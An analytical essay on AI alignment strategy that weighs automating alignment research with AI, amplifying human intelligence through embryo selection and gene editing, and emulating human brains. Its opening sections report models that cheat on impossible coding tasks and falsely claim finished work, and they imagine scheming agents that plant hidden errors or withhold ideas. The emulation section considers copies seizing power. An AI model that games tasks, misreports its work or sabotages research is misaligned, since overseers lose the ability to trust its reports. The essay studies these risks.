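Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a measured score has improved, as Chen and colleagues did. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound, what their interpretation of it predicts, and whether that interpretation fits the rest of the data. This requires judgement, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting it. In "conceptual research", experiments and mathematics can't settle a question before people have to decide, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism, where people have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

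He considers much alignment research normal science, including experiments that provoke deception in a model or trace how it computes an answer. Other work is conceptual, such as working out how a future system might go wrong, choosing an overall strategy, or judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. An AI system that is bad at conceptual work may write persuasive nonsense, and people may reward it for doing so.

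Capability research also involves some conceptual work, but a reader commented under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that its success ultimately shows up in objective measures such as revenue, whereas people can evaluate alignment only by their own fallible judgement. A company whose new training method fails can also try another. The reader concluded that capability research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. This would be worse than Gao's equal acceleration, because alignment would fall further behind.

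Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Some errors will be unlike any that a person would make. For instance, an agent might put a test of scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers could also rush because there is so much work to check.

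Current models sometimes claim to have finished tasks that they haven't. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished 29% of the time. People can catch these false claims because they know the tasks are impossible, but they will seldom know whether an open research question can be answered.

Even correct research can mislead people who combine it badly. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is scheming, then read ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, fifty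 times as high. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions, and a reviewer could read all ten papers without finding a mistake in any of them.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the checking. He suggests that researchers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge such work directly, can use the model to reach the right results. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets readers find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to help predict how it would do on problems that nobody can check.

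These are worthwhile experiments, and thousands of competent agents could run many of them. But Bowkis and colleagues see a problem with the last step. If people can't judge the work they most care about, they can't confirm that success on easier work carries over to it. Dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to make, and experts will still disagree on some of them. Leike's team at Anthropic ran into a related problem in 2025, when it made little progress on tasks with no clear right answer.

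Part of the disagreement is about how good the checking needs to be. Carlsmith wants it to be good enough to get work from AI systems that matches the best human researchers, and he is cautiously hopeful that building such systems won't require major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues consider the whole chain of models up to superintelligence. Both could be right, in which case the plan would work for a model or two and then become steadily less trustworthy. Carlsmith accepts that even the first handover involves a conceptual judgement, because someone must combine very different kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk. To make that judgement easier, Bowkis and colleagues propose that agents regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies, short enough for people to examine properly.

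Scheming would make all of this harder. An agent that wanted the project to fail could plant errors meant to go unnoticed for years, or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that current models scheme, and he finds it plausible that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research won't either. If they might scheme, he would prefer a different plan. If no other plan were available, he would use them only temporarily and for work that people can check thoroughly, which would exclude most conceptual research.

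Carlsmith also considers the possibility that no amount of alignment research at the level of the best human experts would be enough, whether people or AI systems did it. Humanity could then decide never to build a superintelligence, or it could look for better researchers among enhanced or emulated people. He notes that such people might have an advantage over equally capable AI systems, because they might already have human values, so nobody would have to work out how to instil them.

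## Making people more intelligent first

With intelligence amplification, people far more intelligent than today's best researchers would work on alignment. They might also find some other way to keep the world safe from a superintelligence. The main weakness of this route is that it is slow, because the methods most likely to work produce babies, who would have to grow up before they could do research.

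The idea had some support from the start. In 2011 Justin Shovelain circulated a draft that argued for amplifying human intelligence before building AI. He told Wei Dai that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed, or nearly agreed. Dai published his own argument that July.

### Dai's threshold

Dai reasoned that people below some minimum level of intelligence have a negligible chance of building a safe superintelligence. There must be a similar minimum for building an unsafe one, and he thought humanity was "at best just barely" above it. A safe superintelligence is at least as hard to build, so it would be surprising if the two minimums were the same. If the minimum for a safe one is even slightly higher, people may be intelligent enough to build only an unsafe one.

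IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. About one person in 740 scores above 145, three standard deviations above the average. Dai wanted many more people at 180 or above, roughly the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. To show how much depends on the intelligence the task requires, he imagined that building a Friendly AI took at least ten people with IQs of 200, in which case there would be little point in today's researchers trying.

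One participant objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. The same species invented windmills and space shuttles, and a less intelligent species might have invented both too, only much later. Dai replied that he had a limit of about 100 years in mind, because enhanced or emulated people would probably arrive by then without any special effort. With that limit, the threshold again depends on whether people of present ability can solve alignment in the time they have.

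Another participant remarked that people seem barely clever enough for many things when those things are just becoming possible. This is a good objection to the first half of Dai's argument. Researchers at any frontier will feel that they are near their limits, and that feeling is little evidence of how far away the next achievement is. The objection doesn't refute the second half, but we don't know how much more ability building a safe superintelligence would take. Somebody asked Dai for evidence that researchers as able as von Neumann would have even twice the chance of success, and he had none to offer. He expected that if such people couldn't attempt a Friendly AI without unacceptable risk, they would realise it and look for a more indirect way, such as making people more intelligent still.

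That answer relies on better judgement coming with greater intelligence, and so does Dai's claim that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe superintelligence rises and then falls with the builders' intelligence, so that a graph of it looks like an upside-down U. The risk is the chance that they can build one, multiplied by the chance that they go ahead and get it wrong. With invented numbers:

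| Builders' ability | Can build a superintelligence | Go ahead and get it wrong, if they can | Risk of accidental disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 95% | 1% |
| Middle | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| High | 95% | 10% | about 10% |

The graph supports amplification only if the gain is large. People barely able to build a superintelligence may still be on the rising side of the curve, where a small gain in ability makes an accident more likely. Dai wanted to get well past the peak and to delay all significant AI projects until the enhanced people were ready.

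### Muehlhauser's five considerations

In 2013 Muehlhauser listed five considerations about amplification and gave a quick opinion of each.

1. Friendly AI might require a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people between 130 and 170 could build unsafe AI with a few more decades, a lot of computing power, and trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted it. He thought the second group could manage Friendly AI too, given many decades and no race.
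2. Researchers could gain on everyone else by keeping a method of enhancement to themselves. He thought this looked "awfully hard". It might work if a powerful method also carried, say, a 10% risk of cancer, since a few devoted researchers might accept that and the rest of the AI field might not.
3. A powerful method would probably spread widely and speed up economic growth and science. Muehlhauser leaned, unhappily, towards the view that slower growth gives Friendly AI a better chance, so he counted this against amplification.
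4. Amplification might make people more rational and better at philosophy, and more of them would then see the danger and act sensibly. He was not convinced that this effect would be large.
5. AI development might come to depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. He thought this was right but probably too small an effect to change the outcome.

He gave most weight to the third consideration and to a worry that researchers lack philosophical skill. If normal intelligent people can't build a Friendly AI within 150 years, he wrote, the likely reason is that they are not rational or philosophical enough. He was not confident that either quality improves with IQ above about 140. He knew too many people with very high IQs who would be happy with an AI that maximised K-complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of something. He also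 cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how IQ and rationality can diverge.

This evidence is weak because Muehlhauser's acquaintances are not a representative sample. He also suggested that atheism keeps rising with IQ above 140, but when a reader asked where the study he had linked showed this, he conceded that it only compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones. Another reader suggested, more usefully, that a pill raising everyone's IQ by 50 points would not make the world rational, but people who took it would learn more from any course in reasoning well. Higher intelligence might therefore help alignment much more if somebody also knew how to teach judgement.

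Enhanced children would not speed up economic growth until they were old enough to work, and by then some would also be old enough to do alignment research. The harm Muehlhauser feared and the benefit Dai hoped for would arrive in the same years, so we have to compare them directly.

### Whether smarter people would build AGI sooner

tsvibt, who worked on alignment before turning to human enhancement, has written at length on both sides of this question. In the favourable essay, tsvibt begins with a "reversal test". Making everybody less intelligent would not make humanity safer from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if people's present intelligence were exactly the safest level, so raising it probably helps. Dai's curve casts doubt on the first step. If people are on the rising side, less able people would be safer, because they couldn't build AGI.

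A stronger argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People who don't mind causing a disaster can also learn by trial and error. Those who want a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they have to think the problem through beforehand. If so, greater intelligence should help alignment more than it helps careless AGI research.

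tsvibt also expects cleverer AI researchers to find it harder to ignore the danger. An abstract risk is easy to dismiss, and people who understand a subject deeply feel its risks as concrete. Researchers who now wave away warnings from outsiders would have more trouble doing so if many people who were plainly cleverer and better informed agreed that nobody should build AGI. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify AGI as the way to cure them. This last effect is probably small. As another writer replied, people aren't building AGI because they fear a shortage of geniuses. They think that they can build it and that it will be cheaper than people, work without sleep and arrive much sooner.

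The unfavourable essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), collects reasons to expect the opposite. tsvibt doesn't believe all of them but says that some give "real pause". The essay divides capability research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in large training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ones. Blue research is short of difficult ideas, so brilliant people would speed it up most. It is also harder to regulate, because theorists need only ordinary computers. Red research would gain less from brilliant people but has the money and prestige to recruit them. Regulation would hardly speed up, since it depends on persuading people and giving them time to think.

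Alignment also needs difficult ideas, but the essay gives reasons why it might benefit less from extra talent than capabilities research does. A new training method can be combined with many existing designs, so one advance in capabilities leads quickly to others. An advance in alignment often shows only that some approach can't work, and every later researcher has to understand it before choosing where to look, so more of the work has to be done in sequence. Alignment also depends more on patience, humility and looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which may not increase much with IQ. tsvibt suggests that alignment gains most from a few extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also gains from a large number who are somewhat more intelligent than average.

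The simple race formula shows how much these differences matter. In the earlier example, where alignment takes 50 years on average and AGI takes 10, alignment has a 17% chance of coming first. Suppose those times are counted from when the enhanced people begin work. If they speed up both equally, the chance stays the same. If they make alignment five times as fast and AGI twice as fast, it rises to 33%. If they make alignment twice as fast and AGI three times as fast, it falls to 12%. To defeat the case for amplification, a critic therefore has to show that smarter people would speed up AGI by a larger factor than alignment, not just that they would build AGI sooner.

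One reader of the second essay estimated that about 7 million people have an IQ above 145 and noted that almost none of them work on the risk from AI. The reader concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. But hardly anyone of any ability works on this risk. Suppose there are 3,000 AI safety researchers and only 5% of them have an IQ above 145. That is 150 out of 7 million, or about one in 47,000, compared with one in 2.7 million for the whole population. Very intelligent people would then be more than fifty times as likely as others to choose the work. However, they may be just as overrepresented among people who build AI. The reader also asked how strategically competent people would be after large-scale enhancement. tsvibt was still thinking this through but guessed that the answer would favour amplification.

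The objection seems strong against small gains and weaker against very large ones. If someone raised the average by a few points, AI companies would have more good engineers to hire. Alignment seems to lack people who can think through a problem that nobody can approach by trial and error, and only a much larger gain would produce many of them. So it matters a great deal how large a gain each method could produce.

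### Choosing among embryos

Clinics can already select embryos. They create several by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each, and software calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculates the possible IQ gain by simulating ten million couples. It assumes that the genetic part of intelligence has a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. This assumes that the genetic score used to rank the embryos captures all of that genetic variation, which no real score does.

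Later estimates are lower. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points, and about 3 with the best genetic score available in 2016. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the upper bound at 6 points, even with the best predictor that the usual kind of genetic study could produce.

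The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a study by researchers connected with Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. It compares siblings, which is the right test because a score can predict differences between families for reasons that don't help anyone choose between embryos. For example, parents with high-scoring genes may also have more money, which benefits all their children. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States, the sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher was more intelligent by about 0.45 standard deviations, or 6.7 IQ points, after a correction for the tests' unreliability.

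We can turn this into a gain from selection. One couple's embryos vary in their scores by about 0.71 of the population's standard deviation, so the best of ten should gain 1.54 × 0.71 × 6.7, or about 7 points. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

| Number of embryos | Perfect score, with the 2014 assumption | Score from the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
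| 5 | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |

Without the correction for unreliable tests, the gain from ten embryos would be about 6 points. The 2026 result is also open to doubt. The researchers kept the details of their score secret because it is a commercial product. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for this reason. The journal's editors published it but acknowledged that nobody else can verify how well the score predicts. The researchers did repeat the analysis with a score built from public data and reported the same general pattern.

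Other sibling studies are less encouraging. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated*, a study of 5,549 American children aged 9 and 10, found that differences between families accounted for most of the link between cognitive polygenic scores and performance. The 2026 study looked at American children of the same age but found that nearly all of the link held up within families, though with a wide margin of error. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* also reports that family-level effects are strongest for cognitive traits. A fair estimate from all this evidence seems to be a gain of 3 to 7 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, and the higher figure depends on a score that outsiders can't check.

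The main obstacle is the small number of embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* notes that each IVF cycle yields a limited number, and that even an accurate score gives only a modest improvement when there are few to choose from. Some of the chosen embryos will also fail to develop.

Raising average IQ by seven points would add few of the people Dai had in mind. If a million children averaged 107 instead of 100, with the usual spread, about 6,000 would score above 145, compared with 1,350 otherwise. But only about three would score above 175, compared with an expected 0.3. Embryo selection alone would therefore produce many more capable engineers but almost no more people like von Neumann, which is roughly the wrong mixture if tsvibt is right about who benefits. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of embryo selection over the next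 fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic. They thought it could become far more powerful if eggs and sperm could be grown from stem cells.

### Many generations in a dish, and editing the germline

Repeated selection would use those laboratory-grown eggs and sperm. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine these with eggs and sperm from other selected embryos, and choose the best of the resulting embryos. They could repeat this for many generations in the time it takes to raise one child.

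Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so nine or ten rounds would raise it by about ten, or somewhat less as the variation ran out. tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) describes a quicker version that selects among dividing cells instead of embryos. This version might achieve the same gain in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if someone can first get cultured cells to divide in the way that produces eggs and sperm.

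Raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise intelligence by much less, because the score only partly predicts intelligence. The essay multiplies the ten by a third, which gives 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. Using the sibling figure from the 2026 study instead gives 67 points. Both estimates are extrapolated from a pattern in living people to combinations of genes that nobody has ever had, so the true gain could be much smaller.

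tsvibt's goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. A gain of 50 points would not be enough for most of the children concerned. If their average were 150 with the usual spread, about 12 in every 100,000 would reach seven standard deviations. Parents who were themselves very intelligent would improve those odds.

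Germline editing would aim for the same genomes by a different method. Technicians would change the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, instead of waiting for good combinations to turn up, and the child would carry the changes in every cell. Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, so a large gain would take hundreds of edits. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly told SynBioBeta that editing many sites at once may be "quite a few years away". Each cut also risks damaging the DNA. In addition, a score can rely on a variant that merely sits close to the one that has the effect. Selection still works in that case because embryos inherit the two together, but editing only the nearby variant would do nothing.

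Both methods face the same obstacle, which the essay describes as the main one. A cell's DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong marks to develop into a healthy baby. Nobody yet knows how to correct them reliably in human cells. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a supporter guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. A sceptic expected about fifty years, because regulators would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before allowing larger changes in the next.

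### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Gene editing in adults would deliver editors into a living person's brain to change the variants in as many cells as possible. The *Overview* gives an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The gain would be smaller than in an embryo because many of the genes have already had their effect by adulthood, the brain has lost much of its early flexibility, and many cells would not receive the edits. Getting the editors across the blood-brain barrier is hard, and they can damage DNA in adults too.

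Brain implants read and write electrical signals through electrodes. Connecting a brain to a computer may not make anyone much better at original thought, since nobody knows what the computer should compute that a brain could use. The *Overview* rates connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue as more promising. Half of the human brain consists of long-distance wiring, which suggests that communication between its regions limits what it can do, and artificial links might increase that communication. Two people could also link their brains to each other. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect within one brain would probably need more than a million, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. The essay gives no firm estimate of the gain and describes the numbers in its summary table as made up. It also considers two even more speculative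 methods, drugs that might restore a childlike capacity to learn and transplants of new neurons.

An adult could return to research within months or a few years of a successful treatment. But adult methods could still be slower to arrive than enhanced children, according to tsvibt's *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the huge number of people already alive, whereas testing an implant on a volunteer takes perhaps a year to produce a single result, and any rise in the volunteer's score may come from practice at the tests. Researchers can use animals to test a treatment's safety, but not its effect on abilities such as philosophical reasoning. The *FAQ* expects adult enhancement to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

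### A child born in 2028

A child born in 2028 from an embryo screened in 2027 would turn 20 in 2048 and 25, a normal age to finish a doctorate, in 2053. Exceptional people start sooner (von Neumann made important contributions to mathematics at about 20), but most children screened as embryos and born in 2028 would have gained seven points at best. If repeated selection became possible between 2031 and 2036, as the supporter's guess implies, the first children with a gain of 50 points might be born between 2032 and 2037 and turn 25 between 2057 and 2062. If the sceptic is right about regulators, the technique itself would not be ready until the 2070s.

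The *FAQ* concedes that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be confident that it will. It suggests that current models have mostly absorbed their abilities from human writing and still learn new things inefficiently. That argument has become harder to make as AI systems have taken on more of the research used to build their successors, but the expert forecasts above still leave a substantial chance that AGI comes after 2050. If the risk of AGI arriving is a constant 5% a year, the chance that nobody has built it by 2053 is 25%, falling to 6% if the risk is 10% a year.

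Speeding up human enhancement can be worthwhile even if the chance that it helps is small. The *FAQ* compares a world in which enhancement removes the danger after 40 years with one in which it takes 50. The earlier date helps if AGI would have arrived during those ten years. The probability of that is about 5% if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and about 1% if the yearly chance is 10%. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be a great achievement for a small field.

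This assumes that enhanced people remove the danger as soon as they are ready. The race formula lets us drop that assumption. We suppose instead that today's researchers would take 50 years on average to solve alignment, and that enhanced colleagues cut the average to 10 years from 2053 without speeding up AGI. The chance that alignment is solved before AGI arrives then rises by about 6 percentage points if the risk of AGI is 5% a year, and by about 1 point if it is 10%. These figures are generous, since people born in 2028 are very unlikely to have such an effect and their more capable successors would arrive later. A reader of *New cause area* raised much the same objection, that an enhanced person born today will not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The gain would be many times larger if governments had held AGI back until the children were grown.

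### Who supports it, and the dangers to the people involved

Most supporters of amplification now also want a halt to AI. Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 against waiting for enhanced people, now supports combining the two, as does MIRI. MIRI was interested in enhancement before it supported a halt. Shulman worked on the embryo selection paper while he was a research fellow there (MIRI's *New Paper*, 2013). *New cause area* (March 2026), which recommends amplification to charitable donors, calls a pause the top priority but adds that people will still need a way out in the long run.

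This work gets little money. According to *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to organisations working on human self-enhancement and empowerment. Even if all of it went to genetic enhancement, that would be at most 2% of the low end of the supporter's guess of $200 million to $1 billion. Supporters see this as an opportunity, and the *FAQ* asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up amplification.

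Polygenic embryo screening is already on sale, but EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026) reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine and the other professional bodies that have reviewed the evidence consider it unready for clinical use. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and that companies face few consequences for misleading advertising. Public support may grow. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which between 13% and 28% approved of testing embryos for intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom's point that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

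Selection among ordinary embryos carries little medical risk beyond that of IVF itself, because any of them could have become a child anyway. The 2026 sibling study found that higher scores were associated with slightly better health and emotional stability, so there is no sign that moderate gains in intelligence harm people in other ways. We know much less about extreme gains. The *Overview* discusses "Algernon's law", the principle that if evolution could easily have made people more intelligent and did not, the change probably had a drawback. The drawback might be one that no longer matters now that food is plentiful, such as a brain that uses more energy, or it might be a higher risk of mental illness. We would find out from the first edited children, who could not have consented.

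The benefits would also be unequal. The scores predict less well for people without European ancestry, especially African Americans, according to a summary of *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*. One reason is that most volunteers in genetic studies have had European ancestors. Couples could pay the same price for quite different gains, and most could not afford repeated selection at $100,000. tsvibt assumes that everybody should have access, because keeping the technology for a chosen few would be unethical and probably impossible. Universal access would rule out Muehlhauser's idea of reserving the technology for Friendly AI researchers, and would let AI companies recruit enhanced people too.

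Greater intelligence would not by itself make anyone kinder or more careful. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares the result of enhancement to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. The parents most willing to use a controversial technology may also be unusually confident and impatient with rules, and may raise their children to be the same. Other people might persecute or flatter the children, and neither would encourage good judgement. One commenter wanted a test of wisdom to use alongside the IQ test, but none exists, so researchers can't select for wisdom.

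tsvibt's answer is to enhance a great many people and rely on chance for the rest. If one person in a hundred has the necessary wisdom and it is unrelated to IQ, a thousand enhanced people would include about ten who have both. The other 990 would be just as intelligent, and some of them would probably go to work on AGI.

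## Emulating human brains first: the case and its dangers

Enhanced children have to grow up before they can do research, but an emulation of a working scientist would begin with everything the scientist knew when scanned. Its owner could copy it and run it faster on a better computer. Supporters hope that emulated researchers would solve alignment quickly and be safer than a superintelligence designed from scratch, because they would start with human values. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, emulations will probably arrive in the distant future, after AGI, or both, so supporters also need a way to make them come first.

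### Starting from a person

In 2010, a LessWrong contributor argued that the world already has plenty of fairly sane and stable minds, so it might be easier to emulate some of them and speed them up than to invent a Friendly AI. The contributor compared a world where scientists build an AI they believe is Friendly, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet with one where they emulate a thousand of their best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If the scientists are wrong about the AI, there may be nothing to stop it, but if a few of the emulated people turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can restrain them.

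In the discussion that followed, one participant reported that people at the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed it would probably be better to have emulations before AI, though further analysis might change their minds. Anna Salamon developed the argument in a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented joint work with Carl Shulman. Both worked at the Singularity Institute at the time, and MIRI (2014) released the transcript. In the abstract of a related talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer start to AGI. The people polled were not a random sample, but the idea was clearly popular among those who had thought about it.

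Salamon mainly argued that people could prepare for emulations before any existed. Nobody knows what the first AGI will be like, but we know a lot about humans. A project could decide years ahead whom to scan and design rules and incentives that work on ordinary human motives. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) treats the choice of the first person to scan as especially important, because the emulation will begin with that person's memories, personality and values. Bostrom added that emulated people could also reason about us and understand us, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains.

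Another participant in the 2010 discussion pointed out that an emulation has to be quite close to the original person to work at all. A careless emulation project therefore has fewer ways to produce something both capable and alien than a careless AI project, whose designers can often get a working system sooner by neglecting safety.

People could also test an emulation more thoroughly than they can test a human now. They could start it from the same saved state a hundred times, offer it a different bribe each time, and give it a narrow job only if it refused them all. Salamon compared this to the panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent such testing.

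Her most striking argument was that emulations could give researchers much more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. Suppose a project with a lead that long gets emulations first and has enough hardware to run them a thousand times faster than a biological brain. Its emulated researchers would then experience 4,000 years in which to work on safety before anyone caught up.

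This would help with the serial work that Soares worried about. At a thousand times normal speed, one person could do 25 years of thinking in about nine days.

Experiments would not speed up in the same way. If training an AI model takes a month, an emulation running a thousand times faster would wait 83 subjective years for the result. Salamon saw this as an advantage because computers would seem slower to emulated researchers, who could then keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. Salamon also expected them to rely more on deep theory and less on brute force. But if Aschenbrenner is right that alignment will advance mainly through experiments, the researchers would spend most of the 4,000 years waiting.

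### Why emulation is unstable

Salamon did not think a world of emulated people would last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so such a world would go on to develop AGI unless research stopped permanently. She listed four stable outcomes: human extinction, totalitarianism, runaway growth in machine intelligence that someone controls, and runaway growth that no one controls. Emulation is worth pursuing first only if it improves the odds of a good outcome. Salamon thought it probably would, but she was least certain that anyone could make emulation arrive before AGI.

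Emulated people might also seize power themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of copies whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Such a group could save one member's mind when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. He estimated that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour.

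Most people would presumably object to being deleted, but some might not. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives may regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Projects would have a reason to scan such people first, so the earliest emulations might have quite unusual values.

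Deletion also lets an owner keep a mind's goals fixed. Experience changes people, but the owner can replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state before its goals change. A government could then staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal officer, and even assign a copy to watch each resident. Dictators today depend on many people who might refuse an order. With this technology, a dictatorship could last indefinitely, though Shulman notes that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution.

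Groups like this might be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would see that as a 90% chance of death. A group of copies could see it as a larger version of the deletions it carries out every day, and could replace its losses once it had enough computers. The threat of retaliation would therefore deter it much less.

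Even if no group took power, competition could change what emulated people value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emulation's work is worth $50 an hour and its computer rents for $10. Owners would make more copies until wages fell and rents rose to the same level, perhaps $20. A new version that did twice as much work on the same computer could then pay $40 in rent, and the others would lose their computers. If the improvement also made the emulation less capable of happiness, or more likely to go insane, anyone who refused it would be priced out. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped start several AI safety organisations, had a similar worry. He suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human, because they have given up part of their humanity for some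 other advantage.

Shulman also thought copied groups could help two hostile countries enforce a treaty against dangerous technology. Trusted copies from each side would form joint teams of inspectors. They would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and regular resets would stop them from using what they had learned to help attack the country they inspected. Such a treaty could halt a race to AGI for as long as alignment took. But competition might produce inhuman emulations before anyone reached a treaty, so Shulman recommended selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations with great care.

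The safety of brain emulation also depends heavily on computer security. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is comparatively safe if the owners of computers can keep control of their processing time. If processing time is easy to steal, one hostile emulation could use it to run many copies of itself. Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. Openness seems to make the technology safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but it may make the technology more dangerous if computers are always insecure. The paper tentatively favours open research and open-source software.

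Their advice doesn't fit well with Salamon's argument about lead time. Open research helps rivals catch up, which would shorten the lead she wanted to use. Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors are slow and its effects would be gradual. Salamon's 4,000 years require plenty of fast hardware, which would also let a hostile group multiply before anyone could respond.

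### Whether the copy can be trusted

All of this assumes that an emulation would have the original person's character. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives reasons to doubt that. Besides a scan of a particular brain, an emulation needs general rules for how neurons behave. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds. They know much less about how the connections between neurons (synapses) strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours or weeks, and most current simulations leave these slower changes out. A person emulated that way might behave plausibly for a few minutes but couldn't form new memories, so would be useless as a researcher.

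Small errors in the slower rules could alter someone's personality. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and a difference in a single building block of one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The memo therefore predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble the original person after long-term use of a drug. It would be recognisably similar but might learn differently and have a different temperament. A worse error could leave it "effectively drunk or insane".

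Such errors could be hard to catch. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment thinking is fairly robust to damage. An emulation might therefore seem normal in its first interview and change over the following months. Because the scan destroys the brain, nobody could compare the emulation with how the original person would have developed. Friends could judge whether it seemed like the same person, but they might attribute a real fault to the shock of waking up in a computer.

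Even a perfect copy might be untrustworthy. It would inherit the human capacity for mental illness, and one critic of the 2010 post objected that power often corrupts people. It might also face conditions no person has experienced, such as living as software, thinking much faster than its friends, or knowing that a fresh copy could replace it within hours. The memo's author doubts that emulated people would be more trustworthy than AI systems, partly because developers can see much more of a language model's inner workings and will have put far more effort into aligning and testing it.

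That comparison is less one-sided than it sounds. Developers could record everything that happens inside an emulation, as they could with an AI, and would find either record hard to interpret. We also have long experience of how people behave when they gain power, and of institutions that limit the damage, but no comparable experience with superhuman AI. However, that experience includes many people who seemed trustworthy until they gained military power.

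Resets help less than they seem to. They suit a guard, who can do the same job each day without remembering the day before, but an alignment researcher has to build on years of earlier thought, which a reset erases. Shulman suggests saving a new version after the emulation has learned something useful, but each new version is a slightly different person, so its values can still drift.

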